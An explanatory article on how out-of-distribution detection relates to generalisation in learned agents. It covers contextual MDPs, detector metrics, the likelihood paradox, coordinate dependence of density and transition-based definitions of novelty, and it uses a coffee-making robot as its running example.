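# How out-of-distribution detection relates to generalisation in learned agents

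## What it means for an agent to generalise and to recognise the unfamiliar

A learned agent is a program that chooses actions, such as the movements of a robot arm or the moves in a game, using a rule it learned from experience. This rule is called a policy, and in current systems it is usually a neural network that maps the agent's observations to actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn a numerical reward. In imitation learning, it adjusts its policy to match demonstrations. In both cases, the training experience (the observations, actions, transitions and rewards or demonstrations it learned from) covers only part of what the agent will meet in use.

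Two abilities matter when an agent meets an unfamiliar situation. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from the training experience. OOD detection means flagging such situations while the agent is running, so that it can abstain by stopping, falling back on a safe policy or asking a person for help. A self-driving car, for instance, might park at the roadside. Researchers have mostly studied the two abilities separately, with different benchmarks and measures of success. In a working agent they depend on each other, because flagging a situation is useful only if the policy would otherwise have failed there.

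### Environments and families of environments

The standard mathematical model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it by five components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a distribution p(s₀) over starting states. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest return, which is the expected sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task), often with later rewards discounted.

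For a robot learning to make coffee, the state includes the positions of its joints, the cup and the machine; the actions are motor commands; and the reward might be one point for a full cup on the counter. The robot can't observe the state directly and has only camera images and other sensor readings, so the model also needs an observation function that turns states into observations.

One MDP describes one kitchen, so to study generalisation Kirk and colleagues use a contextual MDP, a family of MDPs indexed by a variable called the context. The context stays fixed during an episode. It can alter the starting states, the transition function, the rewards and the environment's appearance, but not the set of available actions. A developer trains the policy on one set of contexts and tests it on another, with no further learning during the test. The survey's main example is Procgen, a suite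 of video games from OpenAI in which a program generates each level from a number. In the standard protocol, a policy trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the contexts change physical properties such as gravity or friction, with one distribution of contexts for training and another for evaluation.

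The generalisation gap is the difference between a policy's return on the training contexts and its return on the test contexts. A small gap does not show that a policy performs well, since a robot that spills the coffee in every kitchen, training or test, has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies by their test performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

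A situation can also be new without being out of distribution. Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, whereas a robot that moves from a simulator to a real kitchen meets environments from a different source. Whether an unseen Procgen level is out of distribution depends on how the training distribution is defined. If the distribution covers everything the generator can produce, the level lies within its support, the set of situations with non-zero probability, but if it covers only the 200 training levels, the level lies outside.

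No policy can cope with every possible difference between its training and test environments. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define the problem for ordinary prediction as finding the model with the lowest expected error under a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. They add that this requires some assumption about how the two distributions differ, since no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. The same holds for agents, as it is easy to construct families of environments in which nothing learned in the training contexts helps in the others. Out-of-distribution detection is most useful in such cases.

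### How a detector works

A detector assigns a numerical score to each input, or to each step of an agent's run, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The earliest baseline comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The baseline applies to classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier typically ends in a softmax, a function that converts the network's raw outputs into probabilities over the classes. If the largest of these probabilities is low, the baseline treats that as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

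A network's confidence in its prediction is misleading if taken at face value. One network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Comparing confidence across inputs is still informative, because the network's confidence on real digits tends to be even higher.

If a higher score means "more unfamiliar", a low threshold produces many false alarms on familiar situations, and a high threshold misses many unfamiliar ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax baseline reached 95% at telling photographs of scenes from the small images of ten kinds of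 object on which they had trained a network. It reached only 61% at telling web-log text from the newspaper text on which they had trained a network to label parts of speech. The web logs were close in style to the newspapers, and such mild novelty is hard to detect.

A second common measure, FPR95, is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases. (Conventions vary. In its account of anomaly detection, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts normal inputs as the positive class. Under that convention, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as normal when 95% of normal inputs do.) The same detector can look much better on one measure than on the other. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026)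 tested fifteen detectors on simulated agents in six environments. The best AUROC was 0.958, close to the perfect score of 1, but the same detector had an FPR95 of 0.128. Using it to catch 95% of anomalous steps would mean false alarms on about one ordinary step in eight, or about 64 in an uneventful episode of 500 steps.

Someone must still choose a threshold before deployment, usually without examples of the unfamiliar situations the agent will meet. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) set the threshold using only ordinary runs. At each step, their procedure subtracts the score's usual average from the current score and adds the result to a running total, which never drops below zero. They set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary episodes would reach it. Because the total accumulates, a slight disturbance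 that persists can trigger an alarm, but only after some delay, so they report the number of steps to detection alongside the AUROC.

Detectors are also easy to overrate when they are tested on agents. Their scores tend to drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, because some phases of a task are harder to predict than others. If an experimenter introduces a fault partway through and compares the scores before and after, drift accounts for part of the detector's apparent success. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, instead compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free run. On a simulated lunar lander, this change lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

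### Why an agent has no ready test of novelty

Research on classifiers distinguishes two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the frequency or appearance of inputs changes but the correct response to each stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of dogs. Semantic shift introduces new kinds of object, class or goal, so the learned responses may no longer apply, as when a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where X stands for inputs and Y for labels, covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) but not P(Y), while semantic shift changes P(Y) and therefore P(X) as well.

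For classifiers, this distinction determines which ability the designer should want. The network should generalise to the drawn dog, because "dog" is still the right output, but reject the selfie, because every available output would be wrong. An input counts as novel if its class was absent from training, which the designer can check against the list of classes. The same check shows whether the classifier could have been right.

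An agent has no such list because, as Nasvytis and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning data contain no labels. The classifier's definition therefore doesn't apply. The coffee robot's outputs are motor commands, and the same commands are available in every kitchen. Its inputs also differ from a classifier's, because its actions help determine what it observes next.

*Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an article from Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems in Germany, gives an example of what a detector misses if it works on appearance alone. An agent has learned to stack cubes, and at test time someone replaces one cube with a bigger cube or a sphere. The detector would flag either replacement because both look different from anything in training. But the agent may well be able to stack the bigger cube, and only the sphere requires something it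 never learned.

Researchers use several substitutes for the missing labels. Nasvytis and colleagues divide anomalies by the part of the decision process they disturb. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works, while a semantic anomaly changes the transition function. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a vehicle trained by day that has to drive at night (sensory) and a vehicle whose tyres have a different grip (semantic). *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on fast detectors, uses the same division. "Semantic" has a different meaning here than in classification, where a change in grip would not count as a semantic shift because it introduces no new kind of object and sets no new goal.

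Yang and colleagues propose a stricter rule for agents that were not designed to transfer, such as many game-playing programs. The model should treat any departure from its training inputs as out of distribution and decline to act. This rule is simple, but it gives up on generalisation in advance. A Fraunhofer article describes it as the assumption that "everything new is dangerous". The rule depends on which situations the agent knows rather than which it can handle. The article treats the assumption as a limiting first step, because an agent may handle a new situation by generalising what it has learned.

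### Four cases in one kitchen

Suppose a developer has trained a robot to make coffee in a single kitchen, and then one thing changes. Robotics researchers already test for such disturbances. In one task of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots in open-ended settings, a person pushes the coffee machine aside while the robot pours in the beans, and the robot has to realign the bag with the hopper.

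If someone repaints the walls around a robot, most of its camera images will look different, but the layout, the motors and the task stay the same. Only the observation function of the decision process changes.

A robot might start in a corner of the kitchen that it never visited in training. The starting state is new, but the motors and the floor behave as before. Mittag and colleagues describe this type of case as a gap in detectors that monitor only transitions, because each step remains predictable even though the agent is in unfamiliar territory.

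If a motor in one of the arm's joints weakens, the images can still look ordinary, but the same command moves the arm less far than before, so the transition function has changed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a study of agents that ask an expert for help, lists mechanical wear and tear among the reasons why real-world agents cannot avoid a shift away from their training conditions.

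The last case adapts an example by the AI safety researcher Benjamin Plaut. A vase stands between the robot and the coffee machine, and the training kitchen never contained one. The robot's sensors and motors work as well as ever, but it has no evidence about whether breaking a vase matters.

| Case | Is this new? | Will it cope? |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | Yes, in nearly every image | Probably, if the policy does not depend on wall colour |
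| Unvisited corner | Yes in location, no in how things move | Probably, if what it learned elsewhere carries over |
| Weakened motor | Barely, in any single image; yes, in how the arm responds | Perhaps not: it may drop or spill the cup |
| Vase in the way | Yes, a new kind of object | It can still make coffee, but may break the vase |

These entries are assumptions about an imaginary robot, and the "probably" in two of them overstates what present methods can do. Kirk and colleagues report that policies trained and tested in a single environment do badly after even slight changes to it, and often fail when only the random starting conditions are new. Still, the robot's failures and the detector's alarms don't always coincide, so the two columns can differ in either direction. An alarm at the new paint could stop a robot that would have made the coffee without trouble. A detector that examined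 images one at a time could miss the weak motor until the robot had dropped the cup.

Which of the four situations lies outside the robot's training experience depends on what "outside" means, and the literature contains four main views. In the first, a situation is outside when the agent's observations, or the features a network computes from them, are unlike the training data. In the second, it is outside when the rules of the environment (its transition function) differ from those in training. In the third, it is outside when the particular trained agent cannot handle it, however familiar it looks. In the fourth, it is outside when the training experience is consistent with several different actions and doesn't determine which is right.

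## The view that a situation is outside when it is unlike the training data

The most direct way to define an unfamiliar situation is to compare it with the training data. The main argument for this view is that novelty then depends only on the data. Someone with the coffee robot's training images can judge whether a new image is unfamiliar without knowing what the robot should do next, whether its policy would succeed, or even which policy the developer trained. This suits agents, which have no class labels to check against, and lets a developer build a detector before anything has gone wrong.

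*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a version of this idea from 1994, which is to estimate how densely the training inputs cover each region and make no prediction where coverage is thin. The network probably had too few training examples there to learn a reliable response.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

A detector needs a precise boundary between observations that are like the training data and those that are not. The training data are a list of points x₁, …, x_N, each one observation written as d numbers. For a camera image, the numbers are the brightness of each pixel in each colour. For a simpler example, suppose the robot observes only its position on the kitchen floor (d = 2) and repeatedly drove around a central island during training, so its data form a ring.

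The **convex hull** is the set of all weighted averages of the training points:

Hull = { w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N : every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_N = 1 }

In two dimensions, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. As *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes, a standard linear-programming routine can check whether a new point is a weighted average of the training points, and so lies in the hull. For the ring of points around the island, the hull includes the island, where the robot has never been.

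The **support** of a distribution is the region where its probability density p(x) is above zero, written { x : p(x) > 0 }. The density is the amount of probability per unit of area or volume around x. The support of the robot's data is the ring without the island.

A **density level set** raises the threshold from zero to some λ, giving { x : p(x) > λ }. The developer usually chooses λ so that the set holds a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. Under mild conditions, this is also the smallest region that holds that share, which *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) calls a minimum volume set. In the kitchen, the set would keep the parts of the ring that the robot often used and drop the rarely used edges.

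The last construction measures **distance to a manifold**. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly of many dimensions, which looks flat when seen from close up. If M is a manifold on or near which the training data lie, a point x counts as inside when its distance to the nearest point of M is at most some tolerance ε:

min over m in M of ‖x − m‖ ≤ ε

For the ring, M is a circle around the island, a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional floor.

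### Why almost every image falls outside the convex hull

The convex hull works tolerably on a kitchen floor but not for images. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The threshold is about 11 trillion points at d = 100, and even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

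Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the inner ball with 95% of the radius contains only 0.6% of the volume. Nearly every point is therefore close to the surface, with few others further out to enclose it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point about ordinary test data, which falls outside the convex hull of the training data even when it comes from the same distribution.

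Even if images vary in only a few ways, they may not escape this problem. Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem in artificial data from a one-dimensional curve that twisted through many dimensions. The hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve, and for a twisting curve that space can have many dimensions. They also tested the features that a pretrained network computes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they kept 10 of the network's 512 features, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features the figure was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

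Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that 512 features overstate the number of dimensions a network uses. He compressed the activity of each network's last hidden layer into a low-dimensional space and found most test points inside the hull there. Even in that space, though, being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion. The two papers disagree about whether networks interpolate, but neither proposes using the hull to predict where a network will succeed.

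A hull-based detector on the coffee robot's camera would flag almost every frame, including frames from the training kitchen. It would also accept some strange images, such as the pixel-by-pixel average of two training images, which looks like a double exposure but lies inside the hull by definition.

### Why density can rank foreign images as more familiar

The support has a different weakness, which is that a finite sample can't reveal where the density is exactly zero. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere, so the support includes every possible image. Practical detectors therefore use a level set with a threshold above zero. They estimate the density with a generative model, a network that learns the distribution of its training data and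 can produce new samples from it. The density that the model assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether likelihood distinguishes images like the training data from other images. They used Glow, a normalising flow, which is an invertible network that turns random noise into images and allows an exact calculation of their density. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389, so the model assigned the house numbers a much higher likelihood than new images of the kind it had trained on. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit is a factor of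 two in density.

The result also held for other datasets. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave 2.958 bits per dimension to new clothing and 1.833 to handwritten digits. Two other families of generative model behaved the same way. However, the effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Stranger still, these models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high likelihood, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 generates pictures that resemble CIFAR-10.

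Researchers first attributed the problem to the models. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists two such explanations: the models estimate the density badly, or low-level features that many datasets share dominate the likelihood. If either fully explained the problem, a good enough model would solve it.

### The same point in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would not be enough, because density depends on how one records the data. Suppose a sensor gives a reading x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so high readings are more common. A reading of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a reading of 0.1 has density 0.2, so a level-set detector would rate 0.1 as more anomalous.

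Now suppose that another engineer stores the same reading as v = x⁴. No information is lost, since anyone can recover x from v. The density changes according to the change-of-variables formula, which divides the old density by the rate at which the new variable stretches the old one:

p_V(v) = p_X(x) / |dv/dx| = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²)

The ranking of the two readings reverses, and recording the square of the reading removes the ranking altogether.

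| Reading stored as | Density | Score when x = 0.9 | Score when x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | about 0.62 | 50 |

The probabilities are the same in all three versions. For example, a reading of 0.1 or less always has a 1% chance. In the last version, that 1% sits in an interval only 0.0001 wide, which is why the density there is so high. Suppose each engineer sets a detector to reject the least dense 5% of readings. The two detectors have the same false-alarm rate, but no reading triggers both, because the engineer who stores x rejects readings below about 0.22 and the one who stores x⁴ rejects readings above about 0.97.

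Le Lan and Dinh prove that the example is typical. For almost any positive scoring of the points, some continuous and invertible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score. They also prove that requiring a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can leave the whole distribution unchanged and still swap the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen anomaly. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) shows the same problem in working detectors, including a normalising flow.

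Pixel values reflect choices about sensors, image processing and resolution that had nothing to do with detecting anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh hold that whether a scene is abnormal should not depend on such choices, at least when data are unlimited. A defender of density can reject that principle and argue that pixel values are a reasonable choice, and that nobody stores a camera image as its fourth power. But the defender then has to justify a particular way of recording the data, so novelty is no longer a fact about the data alone.

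One remedy is to score each point by the ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is a second, "background" distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose q, which amounts to guessing what the anomalies will look like. Whether a point lies in the support is also unaffected by a smooth change of coordinates, since a density of zero stays zero, but the support is of little use as a boundary when it excludes nothing.

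### The densest point may be one that never occurs

High dimension adds a further difficulty, even in fixed coordinates. A standard Gaussian, the bell curve extended to d dimensions, has its highest density at the centre, where every coordinate is zero. Yet random samples lie close to a sphere of radius √d around the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance. For d = 3,072 the radius is about 55, and samples almost never come near the centre. A level set, which contains every point above some density threshold, nevertheless includes the centre before any other point.

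Some researchers therefore replaced density with typicality. A point is typical if its log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density, so the centre of the Gaussian is atypical because its density is too high. This solves the Gaussian case, but Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality, like density, depends on the choice of coordinates. In coordinates that make the distribution uniform, every point has the same density and therefore counts as typical. The result also depends on which statistic is used. A sample from the Gaussian is reliably at a distance near √d from the centre, and the average of its coordinates is reliably near zero, so the centre is atypical by distance but typical by average.

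### The manifold hypothesis

Another reply to the failures of density starts from the fact that most possible images are noise. An image with randomly set pixels almost never looks like a kitchen or a face. The manifold hypothesis holds that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of far fewer dimensions. The coffee robot's images have a great many pixels, but they vary with only a handful of things, such as the positions of its joints, where it stands and the light. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives the example of pictures of an object under changing illumination, and attributes the low-dimensional structure to physical laws.

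There is evidence for the idea. Small changes in brightness or contrast lead from one natural image to many similar ones, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) cites supporting experiments on many image datasets, though it acknowledges that the hypothesis is controversial. The evidence is stronger for low dimension than for a manifold in the strict sense. According to *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026), most real data branch and vary in dimension, which a manifold can't do. For example, three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject smooth structure in the numerical codes language models use to represent pieces of text. *Universal topological statistics on triangulated singular spaces* (2026) cites similar findings for images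 and for reinforcement learning. The robot's data could easily branch in this way, for instance where an arm movement can end with or without the cup in the gripper.

The hypothesis also needs limits on how sharply the manifold can bend. Without them, a sharply curving surface can pass through any finite set of points. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that a smooth, closed, two-dimensional surface can reproduce the distances within any finite dataset almost exactly, if its shape may depend on the data. A boundary based on distance to a manifold therefore requires limits on bending as well as a tolerance ε. It also requires a specified way of measuring distance, because a change of coordinates can alter which of two points is further from the surface.

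### A geometric explanation of the likelihood paradox

Low dimension explains how a model can assign high density to images of house numbers yet never generate one. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, note that the probability of a region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume, so a thin enough region can have an enormous density and a negligible probability.

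They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. One cloud is a flat disc, with width σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. It stands for the familiar data and holds almost all the probability. The other, far away, is a needle with length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two. It stands for the foreign data and has a small probability δ. The needle's centre is denser than the disc's whenever ε is smaller than σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, it is about ten times as dense, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

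Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data around a point can vary. The disc's is two and the needle's is one. On this account, images of house numbers are like the needle because they are simpler than images of animals and vehicles, and so vary in fewer directions. This also explains why the effect is one-sided. A model trained on simple images could not give complex ones high density without also giving them a large probability, and it would then generate them.

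Kamkari and colleagues turn the explanation into a detector with two thresholds. It flags an image if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the local dimension around the image is small. They estimate this dimension from the trained model. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.063 on house numbers, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The two-threshold detector reached 0.936. For clothing against handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 0.073 to 0.951. Against CelebA, a set of face photographs, it rose only from 0.391 to 0.655.

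The faces suggest that foreign images differ from familiar ones in more than dimension. The explanation also assumes that the two kinds of data lie on manifolds that never overlap. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of such assumptions because any noise blurs the separation. The field has not settled on this account. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still cites the paradox as a reason for new methods, and lists earlier corrections based on likelihood ratios, image complexity and typicality.

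### Detectors built on a classifier

Many popular detectors use a trained classifier's uncertainty, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline, or its internal features, instead of estimating a density. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores measure something other than whether the input came from a different distribution. An uncertainty score measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to assign, and a feature score measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training data.

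A classifier learns features that help it tell its own classes apart, and its training does not reward learning others. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A standard detector, which measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

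Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by training an "oracle" for networks that had learned from ImageNet. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector has no access to the foreign images during training. The oracle still made mistakes on difficult foreign images, and an error of more than 5% remained for the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

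Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they gave irrelevant features as much weight as relevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given foreign dataset, the distance-based detector's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what the foreign inputs will be.

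Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is foreign, because a classifier can be unsure about images from the training distribution and confident about foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Separating those photographs from foreign ones by uncertainty gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network that had learned to tell cars from trucks, meanwhile, confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of the foreign ones on average. Guessing would have accepted 95% of both, so the scores contain some information.

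Li and colleagues also consider epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. This uncertainty disappears as the training set grows without limit, because the model becomes certain of its parameters, but foreign inputs still exist. In their experiment, which used a linear layer on fixed features, more training data made detection worse. In such a layer, data from one region determine the predictions everywhere. A more flexible model could remain uncertain far from its data, so the result may not hold for every way of estimating epistemic uncertainty.

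Larger networks and more varied training data improve detection, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but the improvement is slow on hard cases. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outlier examples. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved detection on most benchmarks for new classes and lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels still applied.

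### Limits of better generative models

A generative model at least learns about the inputs themselves, but Li and colleagues argue that it supplies only half of what is needed to detect foreign data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x), and a generative model estimates only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follow one centred on 2. The most accurate model of the familiar data is centred on 0, but the best detector uses a model centred infinitely far to the left, because the likelihood under that model falls steadily as x moves towards the foreign data.

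Experiments show the same tension. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. As the flows became better models of faces, they eventually got worse at detection. A diffusion model, the type used in many current image generators, detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on images of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

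Their last objection applies to every boundary described so far. Almost every new input differs from the training data in some way, and a detector is useful only if it ignores the differences that don't matter. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread over 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog about a hundredth of the likelihood of each cat, and so rates dogs as unusual. A model that records only "dog" or "cat" gives them equal likelihood. The right description depends on what the user wants to detect, which can't be determined from the data.

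This weakens the original argument for the data-based view. The view still has the advantage that someone can judge whether a situation is outside without knowing the correct action, but they must first decide which differences count by choosing the coordinates, features, distance or background distribution.

### What the view implies for the coffee robot

The view classifies the four kitchen cases only by how unlike the training data each situation is. This classification does not show which cases are within the robot's model scope, the set of situations in which it responds correctly.

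The repainted walls are the clearest case of "outside", and a detector that measures distance from the training images would give a strong alarm. A detector based on likelihood might not. If the new paint is plainer than the old wallpaper, the images become simpler, and their likelihood could rise, as it did for house numbers.

The unvisited corner is also outside if the detector uses the robot's position. If the detector uses only images, this is less certain, because the images show familiar cupboards from a new angle, and whether that is too different depends on the tolerance ε. The training record also depends on where the policy took the robot.

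The vase is new, but it fills only a small part of the image. A detector that compares pixels would probably give it a lower score than the harmless paint. Comparing features from the policy network instead might remove the effect of the paint, which would be an improvement, but it could also remove the effect of the vase. Nothing in training required the network to represent vases, just as nothing required Li and colleagues' network to distinguish dogs from cats.

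The case of the weakened motor counts as inside, because no boundary around individual images would exclude it. To catch the fault, a detector would have to compare each command with the movement that follows it.

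## The view that a situation is outside when the environment's rules have changed

On the second view, a situation is outside when the transition function T(s′ | s, a) differs from the one in training. This function describes how the environment responds to the agent's actions, such as how far the coffee robot's arm moves for a given command, and a policy can succeed only if it suits those responses. The corner that the robot never visited is inside, because commands have the same effects there as elsewhere. A kitchen that looks exactly like the training kitchen is outside if one of the arm's motors has weakened.

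Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) argue for this definition in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. An agent has no class labels to mark some inputs as foreign, so they compare decision processes instead. Two decision processes can differ only in their components, and a change in the transition function changes how the environment behaves. Sensor noise makes the environment harder to observe but does not change its behaviour, so Haider and colleagues do not count it as out of distribution.

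The definition also avoids the coordinate problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised against density. Relabelling the states affects both transition functions alike, so it can't change whether they differ, although the size of any difference still depends on the units.

### A formal theory of novelty

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty in the world, in the agent's observations and in the agent's internal state. A perceptual operator P turns each world state w into an observation P(w). For the coffee robot, w includes the strength of every motor, while P(w) contains only camera images and sensor readings. The theory compares a new world state w̌ with E, the set of all world states the agent has experienced, whether or not it stored them.

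- World novelty: the smallest dissimilarity D_w(w, w̌) over all w in E exceeds a threshold δ_w.
- Observation novelty: the smallest dissimilarity D_o(w, w̌), which compares the states as the agent observes them, exceeds a threshold δ_o.
- Agent novelty: the agent cannot match the observation to any of its known internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for novel inputs.

Only someone with full knowledge of the world can check for world novelty. The three kinds of novelty also don't always occur together. Boult and colleagues call a world novelty that leaves no trace in the observations "imperceptible", and one that the agent fails to flag "ignored". A glitch in the transmission of a familiar scene is "faux" novelty, because it produces a new observation of an unchanged world.

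These definitions leave the choice of dissimilarity open, and a designer who chose the distance between images would be back with the first view. Boult and colleagues make a different choice for CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole by pushing left or right. They start the old and the new world from the same observation, take the same action in both, and compare the results:

D_o(w, w̌) = average over t of ‖ P(T(M(w, x̌_t), a*_t)) − P(T(M(w̌, x̌_t), a*_t)) ‖²

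Here x̌_t is the observation at step t in the new world, a*_t is the action that would be best in the old world, and M(w, x) is the world w with its observable parts set to x. Two states of the same world have zero dissimilarity, because the same start and the same action lead to the same result. A change in gravity is therefore novel, unlike a pole that starts at an unusual angle.

A separate quantity, regret, measures how much worse the agent's action turns out than the best available one. Both quantities are necessary because a novelty can be harmless. For example, an agent that assumed the wrong gravity still balanced the pole as well as before.

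### Changed rules and unfamiliar places

Haider and colleagues' definition has no term for sensor faults, which real agents often face together with changes in the rules. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice obscures the cameras and makes the road slippery. They keep the distinction between sensory and semantic anomalies and call the detection of either "generalised out-of-distribution detection".

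Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of OOD execution in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. In environment-based OOD execution, the agent acts in an environment whose transition function differs from the one in training. In state-based OOD execution, the environment is the same but the agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training. The researchers argue that detectors for changed rules miss the state-based cases, and that a complete definition of OOD execution must include both kinds.

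In practice, this brings back part of the first view, because the robot's designer has no direct access to the transition function and must fit a model of it to the training runs. The rules are the same in the unvisited corner, but the model has no data from there, so its predictions may be good or bad. If an alarm went off there, the designer could not tell from it whether the rules had changed or the robot had only entered a new place.

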